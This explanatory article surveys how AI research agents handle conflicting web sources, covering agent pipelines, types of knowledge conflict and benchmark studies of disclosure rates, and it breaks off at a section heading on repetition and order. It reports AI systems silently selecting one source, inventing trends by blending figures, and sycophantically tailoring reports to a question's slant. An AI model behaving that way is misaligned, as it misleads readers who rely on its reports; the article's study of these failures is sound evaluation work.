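# How AI research reports represent disagreement among their sources

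## What can a research report do when its sources disagree?

A research agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, to answer a question by searching the web. It plans the searches, reads pages over many steps and writes a long report with citations. Companies usually sell this as "deep research", and by mid-2025 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all had such a product. People use the reports for market analysis, policy briefs and reviews of scientific work. Users increasingly treat them as a substitute for reading the literature, according to *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026).

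The pages a research report draws on often contradict one another. Two surveys may report different figures, doctors may disagree about a treatment, or an old page may give a count that has since risen. A source conflict exists when two or more retrieved pages make claims about the same thing that cannot all be true or all be accepted. Few readers will read the pages themselves, so most will learn of a conflict only if the report mentions it.

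In an invented example, three studies estimate the share of clinics with a drug shortage. The estimates are 10 percent in study A, 12 percent in study B and 30 percent in study C. Each has a standard error of 2 percentage points, which measures how far chance in sampling typically moves an estimate from the true share. Only study C includes partial shortages in its count. All three studies are on the web, and someone asks a research agent how common drug shortages are in clinics.

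### From the question to the report

*Deep Research*, a survey of the field by Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), divides the agent's work into four parts: planning queries, acquiring information, managing memory and generating the answer. A conflict between sources can be lost in any of them.

In the first stage, planning, the model breaks the question into smaller queries. It writes them either all at once or one at a time, using earlier results to shape the next query. A query such as "percentage of clinics out of stock of medicines" may well return A and B but miss C, since a clinic with a partial shortage is not out of stock. The agent then misses the conflict before it opens any pages. When the queries are all written at once, intermediate findings cannot change them, which Shi and colleagues consider a weakness. An agent that works this way cannot later search for why published figures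 differ.

AI research agents search for pages and read them in separate actions. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this process as a loop. A search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets, and only a fetch returns the text of a page. The agent alternates between the two until it stops, and the report is then a function of the question q and the pool of evidence D, written r = f(q, D). The loop does not require the agent to open a page before citing it. Among the seven systems that Singha Roy and colleagues tested, GPT Luna 5.6 with web search opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited. A snippet from study C might include the 30 percent figure but not the definition of a shortage, which appears several paragraphs further down the unopened page.

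Snippets can also produce a conflict where none exists. For *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (2025), a paper mostly from Google Research, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues searched Google for "When did Toyota first come?" and got snippets with the years 1933, 1937 and 1955. In the full articles, the years referred to different events in the company's history, such as the start of a division or the release of a first car.

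The agent next condenses what it has read into notes, because a long run gathers more text than the model can take in at once (the limit is its context window). Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes one commercial product, in which a lead agent plans the work and assigns parts of it to subagents. Each subagent searches with its own context window and returns a condensed account. LangChain's *Open Deep Research* (2025) describes an open-source agent that divides the work more strictly. Each subagent is told to attend only to its own subtopic, and an extra model call cleans up its findings before the supervising agent receives them. Condensing is useful because raw web pages are long and mostly irrelevant. But if one subagent reads A and B while another reads C, neither has contradictory sources in its context. The supervisor receives "about 11 percent"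 from one and "30 percent" from the other, and it receives the remark about partial shortages only if the clean-up kept it.

Some agents also keep a store of facts and revise it as they work. Shi and colleagues describe Mem0, a memory system with commands for modifying an entry or deleting one that new information contradicts. Zep, another memory system, keeps the old entry and marks it as invalid from a certain time onwards. Both approaches make sense for a fact that changes, like someone's job title. But if an agent used the delete command on figures from the clinic studies, its store could end up with a single figure, perhaps the last one the agent read, and no record that other studies had found different ones.

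Writing comes last, or nearly last. LangChain's engineers first had sub-agents write sections of the report in parallel, found the results disjointed, and switched to a single model call that writes the whole report from all the findings. That call is probably the best chance in the entire run to notice a conflict, because the findings finally lie side by side. (Both the Anthropic and the LangChain designs also let the lead agent commission more research when it finds a gap, so an agent that did notice 11 against 30 could send a subagent back to compare definitions.)

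Research agents still miss contradictions among their sources. Yu and colleagues examined 100 runs from each of two agents and found a fault they call "contradiction neglect and sourcing bias" in 10 runs of open-deep-research, which used GPT-5, and 23 runs of step-deep-research, which used Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-5 did the grading, and the category also includes relying too heavily on one source, so the counts are only a rough measure of hidden conflicts. All 10 open-deep-research runs with this fault also drifted from the user's request, and nine of them contained unsupported claims.

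In Anthropic's design, a separate CitationAgent then goes through the finished draft and the documents to find passages to cite for each claim. If the draft contains "12 percent", the agent only needs a passage that supports that figure, and study B provides one.

### Where the two sides of a conflict lie

In some of the contradictions an agent encounters, one or both of the conflicting claims come from the model itself. *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) sorts these conflicts by where the claims are located, and its terms are still in use. "Context" means the text in the model's input, including the user's request, the conversation so far and the retrieved pages. "Memory" means what the model has retained in its parameters from training.

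An inter-context conflict, the source conflict defined above, is between two pieces of context, as when study B gives 12 percent and study C gives 30. A context-memory conflict is between a page and what the model learned in training. For example, study B gives 12 percent, but the model would answer 5 percent without search results, perhaps because its training data stops before a wave of shortages. Xu and colleagues attribute this kind mainly to outdated training data and to false information in the pages or the conversation. The third kind, intra-memory conflict, is within the model's memory and requires no pages. The model answers 5 percent when the user asks how many clinics lack drugs and 15 percent when the user asks how many have enough, because its training text was inconsistent. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) notes that added context gives some control over a conflict between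 a page and the model's memory, but not over a contradiction within that memory.

"Memory" can also mean the notes and fact stores that an agent keeps during a run. The model reads these as text, so they belong to the context. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) accordingly treats a clash between an agent's stored memory and its written skills (procedures for carrying out tasks) as a special case of inter-context conflict. If an agent's notes give a figure of 12 percent and a newly opened page gives 30 percent, the conflict is still between two sources, one of which the agent is reading secondhand through its notes.

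The distinction matters to readers because only a conflict between sources is a fact about the evidence, and it would remain if a different model or a person read the same pages. The other two are facts about a particular model. In practice the three interact, because what a model retains from training can bias it towards one source. But a report that presented the model's own inconsistency as a dispute among researchers would misinform its readers.

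### Four treatments of one disagreement

Suppose that the agent has found all three clinic studies. Its report can treat them in four ways, and each yields a different sentence.

- Disclosure: "Studies A and B put the share of clinics with a drug shortage at 10 and 12 percent; study C, which also counts partial shortages, puts it at 30 percent."
- Silent selection: "12 percent of clinics have a drug shortage."
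- Silent averaging: "About 17 percent of clinics have a drug shortage."
- Blending: "Drug shortages have spread from a tenth of clinics to nearly a third."

Disclosure means the reader learns that the sources conflict and which source makes which claim. The report can still take a side. The next sentence could recommend the figures from A and B to anyone who cares about complete shortages, and the reader could check that advice against the claims already described. Giving only "between 10 and 30 percent" isn't disclosure, because it hides which figure came from which source and that their definitions differ.

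With silent selection, the reader gets a figure from a real study, which may be the best available, but can't tell that anyone found something different. Checking another study may not reveal the disagreement. In the clinic example, a careful reader who looks up one more study and happens to find A will see 10 percent and be reassured.

A report that averages its sources' estimates without saying so gives a figure that no study reported. The mean of the three estimates is about 17, but it mixes two definitions of a shortage and falls in the wide gap between the two low estimates and the high one.

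Blending seems to me the most harmful of the four, although it distorts the numbers least, since both come from real studies. The trend is invented. None of the studies measured a change over time, and the rise from a tenth to nearly a third appears only because the sentence puts a narrow count before a wide one. A health official who reads that shortages have spread will start looking for a cause, whereas one who reads "12 percent" merely has an incomplete picture.

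Developers have worked directly on conflicting evidence, but mostly to improve answers rather than to show readers the disagreement. Shi and colleagues list three strategies for getting a better answer: giving more weight to credible sources, having several model instances examine the pages and debate before a final step merges their views, and training the model with rewards for statements that the evidence strongly and consistently supports. A system could still weigh A, B and C sensibly, settle on 12 percent, and report only that number without telling the reader that the sources disagreed.

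### When disclosure is the wrong response

Disclosing a disagreement between sources is not always the right response. Cattan and colleagues give the clearest account of why. They sorted questions by the kind of disagreement in the search results and gave each kind an expected response. They collected 458 questions and retrieved about nine web pages for each. Two annotators with training in linguistics labeled every case independently and settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result.

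| Type | Example question and what the pages contain | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? One page has Wednesday 10 April 1912, another just April 1912. | A direct answer, without alternative views or a show of doubt |
| Complementary information | Is public transport faster than driving in cities? Bus lanes can make the bus quicker in some areas; another page has driving as faster across the US. | One answer that joins the partial answers, without framing them as a debate |
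| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? Small studies found weight loss and lower insulin needs; another page advises people with diabetes against it. | An explicit account of the debate, with a neutral summary of each view |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? The pages have 35, 37 or 38, depending on their date. | The most recent figure; mention of older ones is optional |
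| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? One page has 4 April 2017; another has 30 May 2017, the day the season ended. | An answer from reliable sources that disregards the wrong page |

Answers are complementary, rather than in conflict, if one person could reasonably agree with all of them at once. For example, someone can believe that the bus is quicker in a city with bus lanes and that driving is quicker in most others, but not that the *Prison Break* season came out on two different dates. Cattan and colleagues count complementary information as a type of conflict, and so find conflicts in 297 of their 458 questions. If source conflict includes only claims that cannot all be true or all be accepted, 182 questions remain: 115 with conflicting opinions or findings, 62 with outdated information and 5 with misinformation. They chose the questions to include many disagreements,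 so none of these shares estimates how often disagreements come up in ordinary searches.

Only one of the five types calls for presenting both sides. Doing so everywhere can suggest a dispute where none exists, as in a model's answer about how many people have been on the International Space Station. The model wrote that 258 people had visited as of May 2022, and added that other sources put the number at over 260. The total grows over time, so the older figure was correct when it was published and later went out of date. Cattan and colleagues marked the answer as wrong and contrasted it with one that gave 279 people as of March 2024 and listed the smaller numbers as older figures, each with its date. The second answer contains more numbers but rightly leaves the reader with less doubt, because there was little real uncertainty about the total.

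Silent selection is therefore sometimes fine. On this scheme, a report can give the latest count of countries with same-sex marriage without mentioning last year's count. A report is at fault when it leaves out a source that a well-informed reader would still have to take into account.

All this depends on identifying the type of disagreement correctly, which is easy to get wrong, as the clinic studies show. An agent that compared only the numbers would classify them as conflicting research outcomes. Once it has read the definitions, the findings look complementary: about a tenth of clinics have run out of some drug, as A and B found, and 30 percent have at least a partial shortage, as C found. But unless study C also reports complete shortages separately, nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from its wider definition and how much is real disagreement. And if C is the newest of the three,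 an agent that applies the rule for outdated information will report 30 percent and drop the other figures, as though A and B were outdated. The disclosing sentence, with its clause about partial shortages, serves the reader well whether the findings are conflicting or complementary.

The rule for misinformation has the least support, with only five cases to learn from. It also assumes that an agent can tell an error from a minority view, which is usually true for a television date, but for a medical claim the rule could lead the agent to remove legitimate dissent. The scheme also concerns fairly short answers to single questions. In a long report that someone will use to make a decision, it may be worth including a sentence on why a widely repeated figure is wrong, even though Cattan and colleagues would leave the figure out.

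### How accurate citations can leave a conflict hidden

A reader can check every citation in a report, find them all accurate, and still not learn what the sources disagree on. A citation check compares a claim only with the page or pages cited for it, and the report may cite the conflicting page for a different claim or not at all. A reader who doubts the 12 percent, for example, can follow the link and confirm the figure without finding the source that disagrees.

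The silently selected "12 percent" passes a citation check because study B contains that figure. The blended sentence is almost as likely to pass. A checker that splits it into separate facts will find a tenth in study A and nearly a third in study C. Only the words "have spread" lack support, and they are easy to mistake for a connecting phrase. A citation check is most likely to catch silent averaging, because no page contains 17 percent.

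In a similar real case, a model asked about *Prison Break* answered that season 5 premiered on 4 April 2017 and, in the next sentence, that it was released on 30 May 2017, citing a different page for each date. Each sentence matches its page, but the pages contradict each other, so one of them is wrong. The answer presents the dates as two separate events, a premiere and a later release. More generally, when Cattan and colleagues tested models with an ordinary prompt in 2025, over 90 percent of the models' factual sentences were supported by a page, but the models gave the expected kind of response to only 59 to 68 percent of the questions.

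Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, describe four search runs that all end in the same correct answer, the year 1945. In the first, the agent cites two independent sources. In the second, it cites three pages that all derive from a single evidence root, the original study or statement behind them. In the third, it retrieves conflicting evidence and ignores it, and in the fourth, it cites the conflicting evidence as support. Grading only the final answer gives all four runs full marks. A citation check should catch the fourth, because a cited page contradicts the claim, but will pass the other three.

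When several sources repeat the same study, their apparent agreement can make a conflict look settled. Ten news articles about one study may seem to outweigh two studies that contradict it, even though the articles add no evidence. Zhao and colleagues examined 256 logged answers from Tencent's search assistant Yuanbao that had passed an automatic check for correctness, and found that 33.2 percent cited several addresses that traced back to the same original source.

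Sometimes the cited page also contains the contrary evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues discuss a report which concluded that generating images from discrete tokens looked more promising than a design centred on the image model Stable Diffusion. The report cited the paper on Emu3, a token-based model. That paper does support the conclusion, since human raters preferred Emu3's images to those of SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion. But it also includes a table in which Emu3 scores below SDXL on the GenEval benchmark. A checker who looks only for support will find it and stop. To discover that the conclusion is too strong, someone has to search the page for reasons to doubt it.

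Developers' own tests have tended to check whether sources support a report's claims. In 2025 Anthropic graded its research agent with a language model that scored five things: whether claims matched the sources, whether the cited sources matched the claims, whether the report covered every requested aspect, whether it used good sources, and whether the agent used its tools sensibly. The grader might consider a conflict between sources when scoring coverage if the user had asked for opposing findings, but otherwise none of the criteria required it to look for a source that disagreed.

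Zhao and colleagues define good grounding as a relation between the answer, its citations and everything the agent retrieved, so the same wording can be well grounded in one run and badly grounded in another. "12 percent of clinics have a drug shortage" is a fair sentence if the search returned only study B, but a misleading one if it also returned study C, which estimates 30 percent. This comparison can't detect studies that the search missed. If the agent's queries never brought up study C, the report is consistent with everything retrieved, but the reader still doesn't learn that the 30 percent estimate exists.

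## How often do AI systems tell the reader that sources conflict?

AI systems often don't mention that sources conflict, even when the conflicting pages are in their input. In a June 2025 test, a Google model given such pages properly described the disagreement on only 36 percent of the questions where it should have.

The rate for full research agents is harder to establish. An agent chooses which pages to read, so nobody can tell whether its report left out a conflict without knowing whether the agent came across one. An August 2025 audit of products from five companies checked only whether answers contained both sides of a debate, and some of the one-sided answers may have come from one-sided searches.

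### When the model has both sides in front of it

The simplest way to test whether a model discloses conflicts is to give it contradictory passages, instead of having it search for sources, and ask about the disputed point. If the answer gives no sign of the conflict, a failed search can't be the reason, because the model had both passages.

*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of this kind, with 253 cases from Wikipedia, which tags passages that contradict each other. Annotators wrote questions about the contradictions. Five language models answered a subset of the questions, and people made over 3,500 judgments of the answers. When given both passages, all the models struggled to write an answer that reflected the contradiction.

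They had particular trouble with implicit conflicts, which a reader notices only after some reasoning. In the clinic example, "12 percent of clinics have a drug shortage" and "30 percent of clinics have a drug shortage" conflict explicitly. If the second passage instead read "350 of the 500 clinics had every drug in full supply", the conflict would be implicit, because the reader would have to work out that the other 150 clinics make up 30 percent.

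The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The test was also fairly easy, because each question concerned the exact point on which two passages differed. A research agent may have to answer a broad question from dozens of pages, and these may contradict each other on a detail the user never asked about.

Cattan and colleagues came closer to an ordinary search, using 458 questions with roughly nine search results each. For each result, the model received the web address, title, Google snippet, publication date if available, and the most relevant passage of the page, up to 512 tokens (roughly 400 words). It had to cite a source for each sentence of its answer. They tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen 2.5 72B, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the last both with and without "thinking", a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering.

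With an ordinary prompt, overall success rates ranged from 59 percent for Gemma to 68 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking. These rates do not show how often the models disclose disagreements, because only the questions with conflicting opinions or research outcomes require the answer to describe one. A model can do well on the other four types without mentioning any disagreement.

Cattan and colleagues broke the results down by type for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking and saw similar trends in the other models. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model responded as expected under each of four prompts.

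| Type of question | Ordinary prompt | Prompt states the correct type | Model names the type, then answers in a second step | Model names the type and answers in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 36.2 | 87.9 | 73.3 | 69.8 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 78.8 |
| Complementary information | 83.3 | 94.7 | 83.3 | 78.1 |
| No conflict | 78.4 | 90.1 | 74.7 | 71.0 |

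Under the ordinary prompt, the model with the best overall score handled about 42 of the 115 disputed questions properly. Its success rate on these questions was less than half its rate on any other type.

One disputed question was where the hot dog originated. A failing answer described only the Chicago-style hot dog of the 1930s, which would leave a reader thinking the origin was settled. A good answer explained that historians debate the origin and that both Frankfurt and Vienna claim the original sausage.

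Cattan and colleagues also reviewed 40 of the model's failures by hand. On disputed questions, the model either presented a single viewpoint or presented several but strongly favoured one. On questions where the sources didn't conflict, or where some pages were just out of date, it frequently expressed uncertainty or listed several possible answers. A general instruction to be more cautious would probably make the model express even more doubt where there is little reason for it, and might not help much with the real disagreements it leaves out.

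The 36.2 percent figure understates how often the reader learned of a disagreement. Cattan and colleagues wanted a neutral summary, so they counted an answer as a failure if it reported two views and then argued strongly for one, even though such an answer discloses the conflict. They don't report how many failures were of this kind, so the true disclosure rate could be slightly or well above 36 percent.

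### Asking the model to name the conflict first

The biggest improvement without outside help came from splitting the task in two. The model first read the search results and chose the type of conflict from the list of five, with their definitions and examples. It then wrote its answer with that label in view. This raised the share of the 115 disputed questions it handled properly from 36.2 to 73.3 percent, a gain of about 43 questions. The model didn't become less accurate by describing more disagreements, since 96.2 percent of its sentences were factually supported before the change and 96.1 percent after.

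On questions without a conflict, the share of proper answers fell slightly, from 78.4 to 74.7 percent, or about 6 of 161 questions. Whether the method helps overall depends on how common disputed questions are. If d is the share of disputed questions, naming the type first changes the success rate by 37.1d − 3.7(1 − d) percentage points, which is a gain when d exceeds about 9 percent. A service that mostly answers questions about opening hours would therefore do slightly worse if it applied the method to every question, while one that reviews medical evidence would do much better.

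That calculation treats the two mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. A needless "sources differ" about a ship's departure date wastes a few seconds, while an answer about fasting with diabetes that omits the advice against fasting could harm someone.

The loss is also less certain than the gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, including its own, and matched human verdicts on 89 of 100 examples. At that error rate, it would misgrade around 18 of the 161 conflict-free answers, so a difference of 6 could easily be noise. A rise of 43 in 115 is much too large to come from grading errors, unless the judge was biased toward the style of answer that the two-step prompt produces.

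The gain varied a lot between models, so a developer can't assume that a prompt that works for one will work for another. Averaged over all types of question, the gain was 13.3 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 3.3 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Gemma 3 27B gained 16.8 points when it named the type and answered in one step.

Much of the difficulty lies in recognizing the disagreement. When Cattan and colleagues asked models only to classify the type of conflict, the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was right on 65.3 percent of questions and the worst, Qwen, on 53.1 percent. A model that always answered "no conflict" would have scored 35 percent. When the prompt stated the correct type, Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking handled 87.9 percent of the 115 disputed questions properly and also improved on the conflict-free ones, so it was evidently able to write a fair account of a debate. Recognition isn't the whole problem,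 though, because the model still mishandled about 14 disputed questions.

People also found the classification hard, since they had to read every search result closely to tell conflicting pages from complementary ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote a separate answer from each result so that annotators could quickly see whether the results agreed. Annotators were instructed to treat these answers as optional hints and to ignore any that looked invented.

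All these models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and companies have since replaced most of them, so the percentages are not estimates for current models. None of the models acted as a research agent. Each had all the retrieved passages available as it wrote its answer, so the test couldn't detect conflicts that an agent loses while searching or taking notes.

### Debate questions put to commercial products

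In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues tested finished products through their public web pages to find out what reaches users. They collected answers in August 2025 from You.com, Microsoft's Bing and Copilot, Perplexity, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Most of these offered both a search mode with fairly short answers and a deep research mode with longer ones.

The test had 303 questions. Experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine contributed 135, and the other 168 were debate questions from ProCon, a nonpartisan website that sets out the arguments on contentious issues. Only the debate questions count towards the results for balance. Their wording deliberately leans towards one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

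GPT-5 split each answer into separate statements and marked each one as agreeing with the slant of the question, disagreeing with it or neutral. It also rated the answer's tone on a five-point scale. An answer counted as one-sided unless it had at least one statement that agreed and one that disagreed. It counted as overconfident if it was one-sided and its tone got the top rating, "strongly confident".

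This standard is lenient in that a hundred-sentence case against alternative energy would count as balanced if it included one sentence saying that solar power can replace coal in some places. It is also odd, because an answer made up entirely of neutral statements presents neither side and so counts as one-sided.

| Product | Search mode: one-sided | Search mode: overconfident | Deep research: one-sided | Deep research: overconfident |
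|---|---|---|---|---|
| You.com | 51.6% | 19.4% | 63.1% | 19.6% |
| Microsoft (Bing; Copilot Think Deeper) | 48.7% | 29.5% | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity | 83.4% | 81.6% | 63.1% | 5.6% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | 69.7% | 16.4% | 54.7% | 15.2% |
| OpenAI, GPT-4.5 | 90.4% | 70.7% | not tested | not tested |
| Google Gemini | not tested | not tested | 80.1% | 11.2% |

Longer reports weren't reliably less one-sided. The rate of one-sidedness was lower in deep research mode for Perplexity and GPT-5 but higher for You.com and Microsoft. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues write at one point that deep research agents improve balance, but their figures show this for only two of the four products with both modes.

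The GPT-5 result is the most informative because it compares two modes of one model. Its answers averaged 35 statements in search mode and 142 in deep research mode. Despite their length, more than half of the deep research reports contained no statement against the slant of the question, though one would have been enough for a report to count as balanced.

The longer reports were worded more cautiously, but most still left out the opposing case. Nearly all of Perplexity's one-sided search answers were strongly confident (81.6 out of 83.4 percentage points), compared with fewer than a tenth of its one-sided deep research reports (5.6 out of 63.1). Cautious wording is a poor substitute for telling the reader that sources conflict. A health official who reads "About 12 percent of clinics appear to have a drug shortage" would know to be a little careful with the number, but not that another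 study, which counted partial shortages, found 30 percent.

Some of the most extreme figures are hard to trust. Gemini's deep research answers averaged only 24 statements, of which 12.4 percent addressed the question, or about three per answer. Copilot Think Deeper's averaged about five relevant statements. Three is very few for a product sold for its long reports, and may be because the scripts that collected the answers captured only part of each one, perhaps an outline or an opening. An answer with so little relevant material could easily omit one side of a debate. In GPT-5's deep research reports, 87.5 percent of the statements were relevant, well over a hundred per report.

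You.com also had a second research mode, ARI, which the table leaves out. It drew on nearly 200 sources per answer, and its one-sided rate was 0.0 percent. A perfect score on 168 slanted questions would be surprising for any system, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues exclude it from their range for deep research, 54.7 to 94.8 percent. Very broad searching could explain the score, but confirming that would require a closer look at the ARI answers.

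The judge's accuracy is another reason for caution. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared its confidence ratings with those of human annotators on 100 answers and found a correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.62 for judgments of whether a source supports a statement, also on 100 examples. They report no such comparison for the labels "agree", "disagree" and "neutral", on which the one-sided rates depend entirely. If the judge tended to mark mild concessions as neutral, for instance, every product would look more one-sided than it was.

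### Did the one-sided answers hide a conflict?

A one-sided answer doesn't prove that the system had conflicting sources and left one out. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues compared each answer with the slant of the question but didn't check whether the pages the product found disagreed with one another.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked GPT-5's deep research mode "why should we ban bottled water?" and got a case mainly for a ban. When they asked why we should not ban it, they got a case mainly against. The web clearly had material for both reports, and they see the shift as sycophancy, the tendency of a model to go along with what the user seems to believe.

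This could have happened in at least two ways. The agent may have turned the question into search queries such as "reasons to ban bottled water", retrieved only pages that argued for a ban, and summarized them faithfully. The report would then have had no conflict to disclose, because the agent had left out the other side when it planned its search. Or the agent may have found pages on both sides and used only those that suited the question, which is silent selection. The reader gets the same report either way, but the agent needs to search for opposing evidence in the first case and report the evidence it already has in the second.

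It is also debatable whether the bottled-water answers were wrong. Someone who asks why we should ban bottled water might be preparing one side of a school debate, and a list of arguments for a ban would answer their question. The question about alternative energy, however, assumes that alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels, which is disputed. An answer that explains why without mentioning the dispute endorses that assumption. The rates of one-sided answers include both kinds of question, so they probably overstate how often readers were misled.

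### Agents caught between two instructions

A July 2026 experiment measured disclosure more directly than the product audit did, though it studied a different kind of conflict. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Prakhar Pandey gave agents a memory of the user's habits and a written procedure from the developer that contradicted it. In one scenario, the memory recorded that the user always deploys software to an old server, while the procedure required a new one. The user asked the agent only to start the deployment, so the agent had to choose a server. Pandey tested whether it would mention the contradiction.

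Pandey wrote 52 such scenarios and ran each one three times under each of three conditions on three models with downloadable weights: Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. Of the 1,404 planned runs, 1,383 finished. The agent stated the conflict in 5.1 percent of them, stopped to ask the user in 5.9 percent, and gave no sign of the conflict in 89.0 percent.

Often the agent didn't disclose the conflict because it wrote no text. In 887 runs it resolved the conflict by calling a tool, such as the command that starts a deployment, and in 98.8 percent of those it wrote nothing. Of the 506 runs that did produce text, the agent mentioned the conflict or asked about it in 152, or 30 percent. A research agent always delivers text at the end, so the 30 percent is perhaps a slightly better guide to its behaviour than the 11 percent for all runs. But the two rates aren't directly comparable, because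 stopping to ask a question always produces text.

Pandey classified the responses with a fixed rule that looked for certain wordings, so an agent that acknowledged the conflict in unexpected words was counted as silent. The true rate of silence is therefore probably somewhat below 89 percent. One person created the scenarios, and nobody else had yet checked them.

One condition added a rule that the written procedure must always take precedence. GPT-OSS-20B stopped to ask in 31 of 155 runs without the rule but only 11 of 156 with it. The effect across the three models was smaller because Llama-3.1-8B mentioned conflicts slightly more often under the rule. In total, runs with some form of disclosure fell from 54 to 45. Still, the GPT-OSS result suggests a risk for research agents. If a developer instructs an agent to prefer government statistics over news reports, the agent may choose better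 sources but stop mentioning the figures it rejected.

The experiment provides fairly little evidence about how agents report conflicts between web pages. An agent can't deploy exclusively to one server and also to another, so it has to follow one instruction or stop, but a report can include both of two conflicting figures. Only one of Pandey's four types of conflict concerns facts, such as a server address. The other three concern what the agent should do (its output format, the steps to follow and its permissions). The models are also fairly small, and Pandey warns against applying the results to the strongest commercial ones.

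The closest parallel is probably an agent revising its own notes during a research run. When it overwrites an old figure with a newer one, it also issues a command without writing any text for the user, so the conflict could disappear from the notes without the user being told. We can't estimate how often this happens from the deployment scenarios, but it is a good reason to check an agent's notes as well as its finished report.

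### What counts as telling the reader

These results can't be combined into one disclosure rate, because an answer that passes one test can fail another. The two-sided figures in the table are 100 minus the one-sided rates, and they exclude ARI.

| Work | Material in front of the system | What counts as disclosure | Grader | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *WikiContradict* | Two contradictory Wikipedia passages | An answer that reflects the contradiction | People | All five models struggled |
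| Cattan and colleagues | About nine search results on a disputed question | A neutral summary of the different views | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking, ordinary prompt |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Whatever the product found | At least one statement on each side | GPT-5 | 5.2% to 51.3%, depending on product and mode |
| Pandey | A memory and a procedure that contradict each other | Naming the conflict, justifying the choice or stopping to ask | A fixed rule for wordings | 11.0% of all runs |

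Suppose a user asks why people exaggerate drug shortages in clinics, and an agent that has read all three studies answers: "Studies A and B found shortages in 10 and 12 percent of clinics. Study C found 30 percent, but it counted partial shortages, so A and B are clearly the better guide." Pandey would accept this answer because it names the contradiction and justifies a choice. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues would accept it because it has a statement on each side. But Cattan and colleagues might well fail it for favouring one side so strongly, even though it tells the reader everything they need to know about the conflict.

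Another agent might answer: "Most clinics have the drugs they need. Shortages affect three in ten clinics, however, and can be serious." This answer also has a statement on each side, so it would probably count as balanced in the product audit. But the reader doesn't learn that the studies disagree, or that two of them found a much lower figure.

For the same reason, the 36.2 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 45.3 percent of GPT-5 deep research reports that had both sides do not show that research agents disclose more than simpler systems. To count toward the first figure, a response had to summarize a known disagreement neutrally, whereas a report counted toward the second if it had a single opposing statement among about 142.

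The rates also have different denominators. Cattan and colleagues counted only questions where annotators had confirmed that the pages disagreed, and Pandey built a contradiction into every run. Yu and colleagues counted neglected contradictions over all runs of their two research agents, including any in which the sources agreed, so an agent could score well just because its tasks involved few conflicts. Working out how often an ordinary user receives a report with a hidden conflict would require multiplying the rate at which systems fail to mention conflicts by the share of reports whose sources conflict. None of these four tests measured that share in everyday use.

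## When a system follows one source without saying so, which source wins?

When retrieved pages conflict, a language model often follows one of them for reasons that have little to do with its evidence. In experiments published between 2024 and 2026, models were more likely to adopt a claim if its text matched the wording of the question, if it appeared twice, if it stated the answer outright, or if it came just before the agent wrote its report. They also favored claims from reputable publishers, but repetition could cancel that advantage.

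Most of these experiments made the model pick a side or graded only its conclusion. They are good evidence about which source wins, but they provide much less evidence about whether a system would tell the reader that it had made a choice.

### Wording and reputation

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (2024), Wan, Wallace and Klein tested what makes a model favor one web page over another when the two disagree. They had GPT-4 write yes-or-no questions on disputed matters, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and searched Google for pages on both sides. A model then answered each question from two paragraphs, one supporting yes and one supporting no. The prompt told the model to use only the supplied text, and each pair appeared in both orders. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer the paragraph supported.

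The researchers then edited the paragraphs to see what changed the win rate. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had no effect or a slightly negative one, compared with a control edit that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding an opening sentence that named the question raised the win rate substantially, although the sentence contained no evidence. Among the unedited paragraphs, those more similar to the question tended to have higher win rates in every model, though the link was weak in GPT-4.

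In the clinic example, the system might well have followed a page that reported 12 percent under the heading "How common are drug shortages in clinics?" rather than study C's more careful page on "partial and complete stock-outs in primary care".

These models are long out of date, and *MillStone* (2025) objects that the wording of the prompts may have strongly biased the answers. Wan and colleagues also removed web addresses, dates and page headings, so the models' answers could reflect how an argument was written, but usually not who had published it.

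Later work on credibility restored information about the publisher. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model saw two tables about a fictional person, place or organization that differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, with both versions equally plausible. The researchers measured how much adding source labels changed the probability of each answer. If a model gave version A a probability of 50 percent without labels and 70 percent when A was attributed to a government registry and B to a social media account, its preference for the registry was 20 percentage points.

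All 13 models favoured a table with a named source over one without. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media accounts. They also leaned towards newspapers with more readers and accounts with more followers. *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) also found that background on the credibility of media sources helped models resolve conflicts. So models can respond to a source's reputation when the input indicates it, but the 2024 experiment had little chance of showing this.

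### Repetition and order

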